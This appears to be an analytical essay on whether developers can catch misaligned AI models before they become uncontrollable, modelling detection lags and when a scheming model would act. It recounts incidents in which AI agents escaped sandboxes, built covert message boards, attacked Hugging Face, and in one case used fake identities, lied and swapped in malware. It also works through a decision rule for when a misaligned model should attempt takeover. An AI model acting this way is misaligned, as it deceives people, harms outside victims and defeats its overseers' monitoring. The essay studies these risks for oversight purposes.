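OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers' design choices can also bring D closer. Astra uses a looped transformer, which repeats some of its internal processing before producing text. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on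 an industry-wide standard.

Some attempts would still be detectable even if developers couldn't read the model's reasoning, since a break-in can leave evidence such as stolen passwords and altered files. But investigators might discover an act and be unable to show that the model did it on purpose. A developer could therefore lose the ability to catch misaligned models well before their attempts become undetectable.

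D probably also comes earlier for chronic failures than for acute ones, because each act gives investigators so little to find.

### From capability to calendar time

A band of a given width could last for years or for months, depending on how fast models improve. Its length in time is

*T* = *n* × *d*,

where *n* is the band's width in doublings of capability and *d* is the time each doubling takes. One way to measure capability is by the length of the tasks a model can complete, using the time a human expert would need for them.

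AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives some values for *d*. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks.

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete cybersecurity tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, with an 80% success rate. Suppose, for illustration, that A lies at that level and U at tasks that take eight hours, a 30-fold increase, or about 4.9 doublings. The band would last 39 months at AISI's earlier estimate of 8 months per doubling, but only 23 at its revised estimate of 4.7 months, which would give a developer 16 fewer months.

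Even the faster estimate may be too slow. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI had six tasks longer than eight hours, and Mythos Preview completed all of them on every attempt. AISI said it was unclear whether these results were the start of a faster trend. Six tasks is a small sample, and human experts have timed themselves on only a few of them. Task length is also an imperfect guide to U, because a model that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as close to taking over.

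Slowing development makes *d* longer. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back a larger training run until 28 August. However, *T* ends when any developer's model reaches U. If the leading company pauses, it delays that point only until a competitor catches up, and a pause by a company that is already behind may not delay it at all.

The timing of a pause also matters. Carlsmith argues that time is especially valuable in the sweet spot, because developers can then use capable models to improve safety. For a plan that depends on catching models, a pause inside the band gives people time to recognize and respond to attempts, whereas a pause before A leaves them with nothing to catch. But Carlsmith acknowledges that people are right to be sceptical of anyone who promises to race to the edge and then stop. Earlier pauses might also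 make later ones easier by giving companies and governments practice at coordinating.

### How quickly models advanced in one field

The speed of progress is easiest to see in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, defines a "High" and a "Critical" level of cyber capability. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026) describes the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cyber capability. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

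On 1 September, just under seven months after its announcement about GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first Critical model. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. If GPT-5.3-Codex had not really reached High, the true interval between High and Critical was probably even shorter.

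OpenAI had little warning that Astra might have Critical capabilities. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published in August, the company says it had run its latest evaluations of the model over the previous few days and had concluded only "last night" that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. By then, people inside the company were already working with the model.

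AISI's tests on The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps, also showed rapid progress. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

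In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. That increase is weak evidence that the newer version is better, because two equally good versions would differ by at least this much more than a third of the time by chance. But the newer version also finished another network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

In the Zero Energy results that AISI published in December, half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took less than 42.6 hours. Half of those by its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took less than 15.4 hours, at a median cost of $168. An attack that fast could be over before a security team sees the alerts, if it reviews them once a day.

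None of these results measures U. Help Net Security lists several reasons Zero Energy may have been easier to attack than a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems were responding to the attack. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Haigh warned that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. Even a model that could break into any company would still have to keep what it took while people tried to disconnect it.

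There is no accepted way to measure the capability band. A test for A would have to establish a model's goals as well as its capabilities. A test for D can count undetected attempts only if the testers planted them. Nobody can test U directly, because that would require an attempt that might really succeed.

Researchers can test some of the abilities involved, such as whether a model can keep copies of itself running while a team tries to remove them. But they have no agreed way to combine the results into an estimate of U. Models might keep failing at one essential step for years, or the next version might manage it. Developers use thresholds such as High and Critical to decide when to strengthen their safeguards, but these thresholds don't measure how much of the band is left.

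## Whether a misaligned model would act early or wait

A wide capability band doesn't help if the misaligned model behaves well throughout it. The model controls *W*, the wait before it makes an attempt, which is one of the three delays that have to fit into *T*. If it waits until it can make an unrecoverable attempt, *W* uses up all of *T*, however fast the developer could respond.

### The case for waiting

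In a 2020 discussion, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger said that by default he expected no warning shot for deception, meaning no case in which a deployed model causes obvious real-world harm because it is deceptive. Part of his reasoning was that if a model is deceptive but bad at hiding it, its developers will presumably notice during training and not deploy it. Any deceptive model they do deploy has therefore already fooled them.

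Finding a clumsily deceptive model just before deployment may well count as a catch, even though Hubinger would not call it a warning shot. He worries about the deceptive models that developers miss. He expected advanced AI systems to resemble one another because many would be copies, and because developers would make new models by further training old ones, which he thought would mostly preserve misaligned aims. A deceptive model might also help build its successor and pass on its aims. Systems with the same aims could fairly easily cooperate, wait for the best moment and act together, and people would be much less likely to recover from that than from one model acting alone.

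A misaligned model that expects its developer to replace it next month has less reason to act early if the replacement will have the same aims, because it then loses little by waiting.

In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo made an argument that does not require the models to cooperate. He distinguished three abilities: taking over the world, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would currently succeed. If all three improve gradually but deception and judgement mature first, a model would know that it was too weak, hide its aims, and wait until it was strong enough. The first takeover attempt would therefore probably succeed. Kokotajlo compared this to a ship whose captain suspects a mutiny. Rebellious sailors keep quiet until enough of the crew has turned against the captain, so he may never see a small, failed mutiny even though discontent has been growing steadily for months.

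The order in which the abilities develop is an assumption, and judgement may well come late. A model that talks to millions of people gets plenty of feedback on whether they believe it, but none on how governments, rival companies and other AI systems would react to an attempted takeover, because nobody has seen one.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a harder line on the most capable systems. "Superintelligences don't give warning shots," they write in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think an AI that could kill everyone would not make the sort of clumsy mistake that lets people shut it down at the last moment. There may be warnings of some kind, they think, but these would almost have to come from a much weaker AI.

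This alone is no objection to the plan, which depends on catching weaker models before a superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky and Soares raise a second worry that is more serious for the plan. They point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Models that are still too weak to be dangerous may never do anything unambiguously alarming. If that is right, A is close to U, and the plan has almost no band between them to use.

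### Why a model might move early

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher in the 2020 discussion, thought it was natural to expect warnings. People deceive each other constantly, and others often find out. He argued that AI deception would produce no warnings only if the systems jumped from barely being able to deceive anyone to a coordinated betrayal. He saw no reason why the usual arguments against sudden jumps in one system's abilities should not apply to a group of systems too. A model can also be deceptive without being good at deception.

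Shah also estimated how likely various warnings were, assuming that capability rises without a jump and that nobody has solved the problem in practice by the time AI systems can do the damage in question.

| Kind of warning | Shah's example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor damage, mostly to trust | An assistant pretends that it cannot use a scheduling website | 95% |
| Conduct comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
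| Major damage | An AI blows up a building and hides the plan from its users | 60% |
| A failed attempt to take over the world | None given | 20% |

The 20% mostly reflected his reluctance to rule anything out, so he and Kokotajlo were not far apart on failed takeovers. But a developer that can prove its model embezzled money on purpose has good reason to distrust every copy, even without seeing a failed takeover. The premise therefore depends heavily on whether a model with very large aims would also misbehave when the stakes are small. Shah asked why a deceptive model would deceive people only about takeovers. One possible answer is that a model with a good chance of taking over later has far more to lose from a petty fraud than one that only wants the money.

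A model may also have little time to act. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a model that is still in training and has an aim its developers would reject. Further training might change that aim by accident. The developers might change it deliberately with a new alignment technique, or they might abandon the model because a competitor has released a better one. Any of these could end the model's chance of achieving its current aim.

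The model might try to protect its aim by manipulating its own training, which researchers call gradient hacking. According to the essay, if a model learns to do this before it can attempt a takeover, training puts no pressure on it to act. If it doesn't, the first attempt may come from a surprisingly weak system, perhaps one that is still worse than people at many mental tasks but much better at others. The essay suggests that dangers outside training, such as a cancelled project or a failing company, are probably smaller, but a model can do less about them.

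A third reason to expect early attempts is that models will misjudge their chances of success. The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024) built a toy simulation of this in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, named after a video-game player who charges in before his team is ready. In the simulation, a thousand AI systems are plotting to take over. Each estimates how many years of preparation it needs to reach, say, an 80% chance of success, and attacks when that time is up. The correct answer is 10 years, and the estimates average 10 years with a standard deviation of two.

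In titotal's simulation, most of the models planning an attack estimated the necessary preparation time roughly correctly, but the one that underestimated it most attacked first. The first attack typically came after about 3.8 years and never came close to the full 10 years of preparation needed. A second version released models over five years, with later models needing less preparation and estimating it more accurately. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature, because the weakest models were released first.

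The result depends on the number of plotters. Each has an even chance of underestimating the task, and the first attack comes late enough only if none of them does. The chance of that is about one in 1,000 with 10 independent plotters and one in eight with three. When titotal reran the simulation with 10 plotters, the first attack typically came after about 7.5 years. With three, there was a decent chance that it came late enough.

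The argument also depends on these plotters making independent mistakes. A laboratory's 100,000 copies of one model probably would not, because they share the same weights. If 1,000 copies made mostly the same errors, and their estimates varied around a common value with a standard deviation of only 0.6 years, the first copy would attack about two years before the average one. In titotal's first simulation, the gap is about six and a half years. If the common value were too high, perhaps none of the copies would attack too soon. The argument is therefore much stronger for a world with many unrelated models than for one with many copies of the same model. titotal expects many unrelated models, but also counts successive versions of a model as different plotters. Hubinger's argument about inherited aims gives some reason to doubt that they should be counted separately.

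titotal's point has a close relative in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the prize was worth. Suppose 100 unrelated models each have a 5% chance of succeeding, and each will act if it believes that its chance is above 50%. The only models that act are those with wildly inflated estimates, and each of them will fail 19 times out of 20.

But developers' safeguards also affect which attempts go ahead. If they discourage or block weaker attempts, the first one to get through will tend to come from a more capable model, which is more likely to succeed. Overconfident models still help in this case if somebody investigates the blocked attempts.

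### A rule for choosing when to act

A simple rule, offered here only as an illustration, brings these arguments together. Let *s*₀ be the model's chance of success if it acts now and *s*₁ its chance if it acts later. Let *k* be the chance that it survives until then with the same aims. Acting now is better for the model if

*s*₀ > *k* × *s*₁.

Suppose a misaligned model's chance of success is 0.2 now and would be 0.9 later. If *k* is 0.15, waiting is worth 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135, which is less than 0.2, so the model acts now. If *k* is 0.5, waiting is worth 0.45, so it waits. The two options are equal when *k* is about 0.22.

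Small changes in how often developers retrain or replace their models could change whether a misaligned model acts early or waits. Suppose the better opportunity is a year away and the model has a 10% chance each month of losing its aims. The chance that it keeps them for the year, *k*, is then 0.9¹², or about 0.28, and it waits. If the monthly chance is 15%, *k* falls to about 0.14 and it acts now.

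A safeguard can lead a misaligned model to wait when it would otherwise have acted. Suppose that *k* is 0.15 and a new monitor halves the model's present chance of success, from 0.2 to 0.1, without affecting its later chance. Waiting is still worth 0.135, which is less than 0.2 but more than 0.1, so the model waits. The monitor makes an attempt today less dangerous, but it also makes the developer less likely to see one. If the monitor also halved the later chance, the model would still act now.

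An early attempt can also be dangerous, since a model that acts now in the example has a one in five chance of success. The plan works best if models act when their chance of success is tiny, which they would do only if they were desperate, badly mistaken or indifferent to failure.

The rule treats *k* as the survival of one model's aims, but a model might accept a successor with similar aims, or its own aims might change so little that it doesn't mind. Either would raise the value of waiting. But *Can the AI afford to wait?* notes that a model that accepts one small change in its aims may then accept another, and end up with aims it would never have agreed to at the start.

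The rule also gives the model only two options. One reader of the essay replied that a model weaker than the rest of the world would probably look for other ways to get what it wants, such as trading with people, asking for legal rights or arguing openly for its values. If a bargain would give it 30% of what a successful takeover would, it should prefer the bargain to a 20% chance of taking over. It might also sabotage a little work now and attempt a takeover later. Small sabotage would leave evidence for people to find, but of the chronic, inconclusive kind.

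The model also has to work with estimates of all three numbers, and the essay's readers disagreed about how well it would do this. One expected any system with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity to behave quite rationally. Another replied that a model might reason well about the world but badly about its own future selves, because its training had never rewarded it for reasoning well about them. If the second reader is right, even quite capable models might act too soon, though some would also wait too long.

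### Unsanctioned attacks in AISI's tests

There is no known case of a model with catastrophic aims choosing when to act. The closest evidence comes from models that attacked real people while trying to finish a task. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had open internet access and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

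In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5, a restricted model made by Anthropic, took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent pursuing one plan, so they are not 19 separate incidents.

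That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers and created several fake identities. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that it used one of them to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the code. When another user called the code malicious, the agent denied it, then swapped in a new version of the malware while publicly claiming to have fixed an honest mistake. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

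The agent left a public trail, kept going after someone had accused it, and used the anonymity network Tor, which set off AISI's security alert. A patient schemer would hardly have behaved like this. The agent could invent people and lie on their behalf, but it seems to have been poor at judging when to stop. Its skill at deception had clearly developed before good judgement, which is mild evidence against the order of events in Kokotajlo's argument. But Mythos 5 was presumably a long way from being able to take over the world, so models' judgement could still improve enough before they reach that point.

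Another agent left messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used them. Hubinger's argument relies on cooperation between copies, which may not need much capability. In this case the cooperation was also easy to find, because it happened in public.

According to AISI, the agents were trying to solve the challenge. Some of the prompts contained a mistake that made the challenge appear impossible to solve without going out of bounds. The mistake cannot fully explain the behavior, because in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still went out of bounds. Nobody had told the agents to avoid using the internet in this way or to leave real people alone.

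The agent's beliefs are less clear. In reasoning that AISI published, the agent wrote, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real," but it appears to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise.

In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) examined how alignment failures had contributed. The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes the main experiment. Researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it carry on or asked whether carrying on would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. The model would agree that an attack was harmful and then go ahead with it, often after wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. It never made the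 opposite mistake of concluding that a simulated target was real, so its errors were not random.

Anthropic also replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, against 0% to 13% for three other models. Mythos 5 was therefore likely to attack once it had reached that point, but the 83% does not measure how often it would get there. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and AISI's own count give a better sense of that, since 34 of the 43 runs involved no unsanctioned action.

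The decision rule helps explain why these attacks provide so little evidence about scheming. An agent that only wants to finish its current task gains nothing by waiting, because the task will be over. Its *k* is effectively zero, so any chance of success now is better than none. A schemer with aims beyond the task could let this opportunity pass and look for a better one.

Anthropic reached a similar view of four other incidents in an assessment published in September. It found recklessness, and reasoning biased towards whatever let the model continue, but no evidence of aims beyond the assigned task or of attempts to evade oversight. If a model as reckless as Mythos 5 also had catastrophic aims, it might well act on them long before it was wise to, giving developers a chance to catch it. But the plan can't count on such recklessness, because developers are working hard to train it away.

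### Models that recognize tests

A model that waits for the right moment to act has to tell real opportunities from staged ones. Models were already getting better at this when OpenAI and Apollo Research reported their scheming tests in September 2025. Researchers have since found that models may do this silently. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, tools that examine a model's internal activity indicated that Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing without mentioning it in its reasoning.

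A patient schemer would need to be able to recognize tests, but a model with nothing to hide could have this ability too. Recognizing a test does not always improve a model's behaviour. A model may behave better if it thinks evaluators are watching, but it may be more willing to attack targets it thinks are simulated, because no real person would suffer.

Anthropic's September assessment gives an example of this second effect. The company built a simulated version of an incident in which Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public library. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because that was true, Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for the real world.

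According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. If training is the reason, fewer models want to misbehave, but if awareness is the reason, some may be waiting to misbehave until they think nobody is checking. Both explanations could be partly true.

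Longer observation in ordinary use might help separate them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it let the model work as an agent more widely inside the company. The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. This doesn't necessarily mean the model had been waiting, because unusual circumstances are bound to turn up more often in weeks of real work than in a day of tests.

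AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls tests for misalignment "still nascent". These tests have to show what a model will do, whereas capability tests only have to show what it can do. What a patient model will do depends on whether it believes an attempt would succeed, and it is hard for a tester to fake a promising opportunity convincingly.

### Patient models are missing from the record

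The incidents of 2026 don't show that misaligned models generally act early, because a list of incidents includes only models that acted. Suppose there were 100 misaligned models, of which 20 would act early and 80 would wait. Every model on the list would be one that acted early, and this would still be true if the numbers were reversed. The list would then be longer, but nobody could use it to work out the share of models that wait without knowing how many misaligned models there were in total.

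Training makes the problem worse. Yudkowsky and Soares criticise developers for retraining a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. This might make models safer, or it might remove the aims of impulsive schemers but not those of patient ones, which have done nothing to correct. The number of incidents would fall in both cases, so the fall wouldn't show which had happened.

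A period without incidents can still be evidence against scheming. Suppose a laboratory puts the chance of scheming at 10% and thinks half of all schemers would be impulsive enough to get caught within a year. If a year passes without a catch, it should lower its estimate to 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%. A second quiet year would hardly lower it further, because any remaining schemer would be a patient one. If the laboratory had instead believed that all schemers wait, its estimate should still be 10% after the first year.

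## How long discovery took in the incidents of 2026

An early attempt helps the plan only if somebody notices it. The discovery lag *D*, from the attempt to the developer's recognition of it, has three parts:

*D* = *D*₁ + *D*₂ + *D*₃.

*D*₁ is the time until some system records a signal, such as a log entry or an automatic alert. *D*₂ is the time from then until a person looks at that signal, and *D*₃ is the time from then until the organisation recognises what happened. More sensors shorten *D*₁ and more reviewers shorten *D*₂, but neither shortens *D*₃ much if the reviewers misread what they see or never tell the people who could act on it.

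The incidents of 2026 provide real dates for measuring these lags. Nobody has shown that any of the models involved was scheming, so the dates measure how quickly developers discovered agents that misbehaved while pursuing a task. Developers would probably take longer to discover a scheming model, because it would try harder to hide from people.

### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report on the July attack traces the behaviour behind it to training runs in May. On 8 May, an agent could not finish its task without internet access, which OpenAI had blocked. It tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the same service asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own, although OpenAI had meant these agents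 to work separately. By 26 May, some of them had used the service to reach the internet.

Staff at OpenAI saw signs of trouble on at least four occasions before the company connected its agents to the attack on 20 July.

| Date | Signal | What staff did | Days until 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw forbidden internet access | The activity continued into June | 55 |
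| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about scanning of the internal network | Responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity evaluation and found the message board; on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop | 23 |
| 5 July | An alert followed the collapse of the package service | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service; they took it offline and rebuilt it | 15 |
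| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity on the service | Responders stopped the evaluation and investigated | 1 |

*D*₁ and *D*₂ were short. Agents gained administrator control of the package service on 26 June, the alert about scanning came the next day, and responders seem to have looked at it promptly. Almost all the delay was in *D*₃. People had found the message board more than three weeks before the company understood what its agents were using it for.

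The nature of the evaluation, ExploitGym, may help to explain the advice of 27 June. Agents in this evaluation have to find and exploit flaws in software, so an alert about hacking-like activity from it is easy to read as a normal result of the test.

The warning of 5 July was harder to read that way, because responders found unauthorised accounts and signs of an administrator-level break-in. They treated it as a security fault, revoking credentials, blocking the flaw the agents had used and reporting it to the software's developer on 6 July. This work was competent, but it did not explain why agents had spent more than a week exploiting the flaw together. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time about the message board, or did not appreciate what it meant. Responders had identified the board on 27 June, but the information had not reached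 the people who needed it.

Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the public internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. The attack grew out of these runs. If OpenAI had paused the evaluations for another week to work out what the agents had been doing, this attack would almost certainly not have happened. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

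The delay also left time for training to strengthen the behaviour. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July came from a research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was available. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind that model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly level, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. A developer that takes weeks to discover misconduct may therefore be rewarding it in training during that time.

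### The attack and its length

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym runs that began on 8 July, according to Greenblatt. About 1,200 of them used the new message board, and about 700 of those later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the board and sent over a thousand messages. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the agents active on the board joined the attack. A reviewer who checked the board once a day could have seen a handful of agents asking for help one day and a large organised effort the next.

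The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

Published accounts give different lengths for the attack because they start counting at different points. OpenAI dates the compromise to 11–13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a count of about 17,600 recovered actions from Hugging Face's later reconstruction. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, posted on a discussion site by skybrian, has another extract. It gives the agents' time inside the company's systems as "roughly two and a half days", but dates the recovered actions from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, about four and a half days.

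Both figures are right, because the intrusion into Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and the wider operation about four and a half. According to OpenAI's table of events, the agents first obtained internal information from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July, and the last recovered action came just under 58 hours (2.4 days) later. The two days before the intrusion seem to have been mostly preparation, in which the agents broke into an application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and later used it as a base.

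OpenAI did not stop the attack while it was happening. Greenblatt found that activity against Hugging Face fell substantially from the morning of 12 July. By then many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the review identified, and the agents had found little that helped them trick the scorer. Longer runs would not have made it easier for OpenAI to notice the attack.

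### How the two companies connected the evidence

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, after an automated system that uses language models to sort security alerts connected several separate signals. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week". If that means Monday at the earliest, Hugging Face detected the intrusion between two and five days after it began. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed it down.

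Hugging Face worked out what the agents had done by running AI analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events. It says that they did in hours what would usually take days. It had first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. A victim without that option would have had a longer *D*₃.

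Hugging Face knew by then that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in, but it still did not know which model was behind the agents or who was running the system. OpenAI had the agents and their records, but did not know that they had attacked anybody. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that led OpenAI to the answer came on 19 July from later runs, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, rather than from the attack on Hugging Face. Some of these agents ran on a different research model. Late discovery of the earlier attempt had made theirs easier, because they regained administrator access to the package service with material that earlier agents had left behind.

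The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. That delay was very short by the standard of the earlier warnings, but in that time agents read 956 stored secrets, a category that includes passwords and access keys, and took control of the underlying machine.

Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. It also told OpenAI that its investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's package service. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI announced the incident the next day.

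OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover the attack if the agents had left its own infrastructure alone after 13 July. Hugging Face had OpenAI's address in its logs and could perhaps have worked out the connection itself, so the attack would probably have come to light eventually. But a victim that kept poorer records or wasn't looking might have had nothing to report.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, which had focused on internal coding work rather than research runs like these. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because these agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate knowing what to look for. Responders can also fail to recognize what an alert means, as they did with the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the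 breach.

A change to the default response may matter more. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity. If it pages them, it expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, responders in effect asked whether they had a good enough reason to stop. The alert that day was not false, so under the new rule they would have had to pause the run if the alert was serious enough to page them.

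In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that their pilot review had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

### Lags in the other incidents

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case and was among the quicker ones to be discovered. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent probed a portal belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. OpenAI learned of this in August, between 44 and 74 days later, and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the probe.

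Another group of OpenAI's agents used a German programming wiki as a message board. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* dates the start to May and reports more than 15,000 edits. By June, a moderator was deleting the agents' pages. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI agents hijack German website, share tactics to evade detection* (2026), the agents responded by making backup pages, and on 19 June one of them warned the others that a clean-up was under way.

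The moderator had noticed within weeks that something was wrong, but could delete the unwanted pages without knowing who wrote them. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, worked out what had happened only in late August, while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised AI activity. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", so the evidence had been on a public website all summer.

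Starting as early as April, three versions of Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error gave the models internet access. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. The dates alone don't establish whether OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its records.

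The dates in Google's case are less precise. The incident took place in May, during a test of the company's Gemini model, and was confirmed in September, between 93 and 152 days later. These dates give little indication of when Google found out.

By contrast, OpenAI quickly found the escape of 20 September, in which one of its research models gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI contained the escape and had reported it publicly by 25 September.

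| Incident | Act | Developer recognised it | Disclosure | Discovery lag | Act to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet during training | 26 May | 20 July or later | By 26 August | At least 55 days | At most 92 days |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | 10 days |
| OpenAI agent probes a Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the government | 44–74 days | 84 days |
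| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | May | Unclear | 4 September, by Reuters | Unclear | 96–126 days |
| Claude models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | At most 120 days | 91–120 days for the earliest act |
| Incident in a test of Gemini | May | By September | September | At most 152 days | 93–152 days |
| OpenAI model gains internet access | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | At most 5 days | At most 5 days |

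Where only the month is known, the lag is given as a range, counted from the first and last days of that month. The acts differ greatly in seriousness, so an average lag would not mean much.

The lags are long enough to matter for a plan that has to keep up with improving models. At the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated in February, the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete grows by about 30% in 55 days and 50% in 84. By the time the government heard about the Medicare portal, the best models could probably complete tasks about 50% longer than they could when the agent probed it.

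A plan that depends on catching models can still work if people discover some attempts only after they end, as long as the damage is recoverable and the discovery comes before a more dangerous attempt. OpenAI recognised the attack on Hugging Face a week after it ended, which was too late to protect Hugging Face but early enough for OpenAI to withdraw the model. If the agents had been able to do irreversible damage during the two and a half days of the attack, discovering it nine days after it began would have been too late to prevent that damage.

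### Discovery and disclosure

Some of the longest intervals in the table include time when the developer already knew about the incident. OpenAI learned of the Medicare incident between 10 and 40 days before it told the government, so up to 40 of the 84 days were a delay in reporting.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters published the story on 4 September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It also said that the industry has no agreed standard for disclosing such incidents, but it did not say when it had learned of this one.

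Without that date, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its monitoring missed the agents for three months or found them fairly soon. A technical fix would address the first problem, but if staff knew about the agents and said nothing, better monitoring would only have meant that the company kept quiet for longer.

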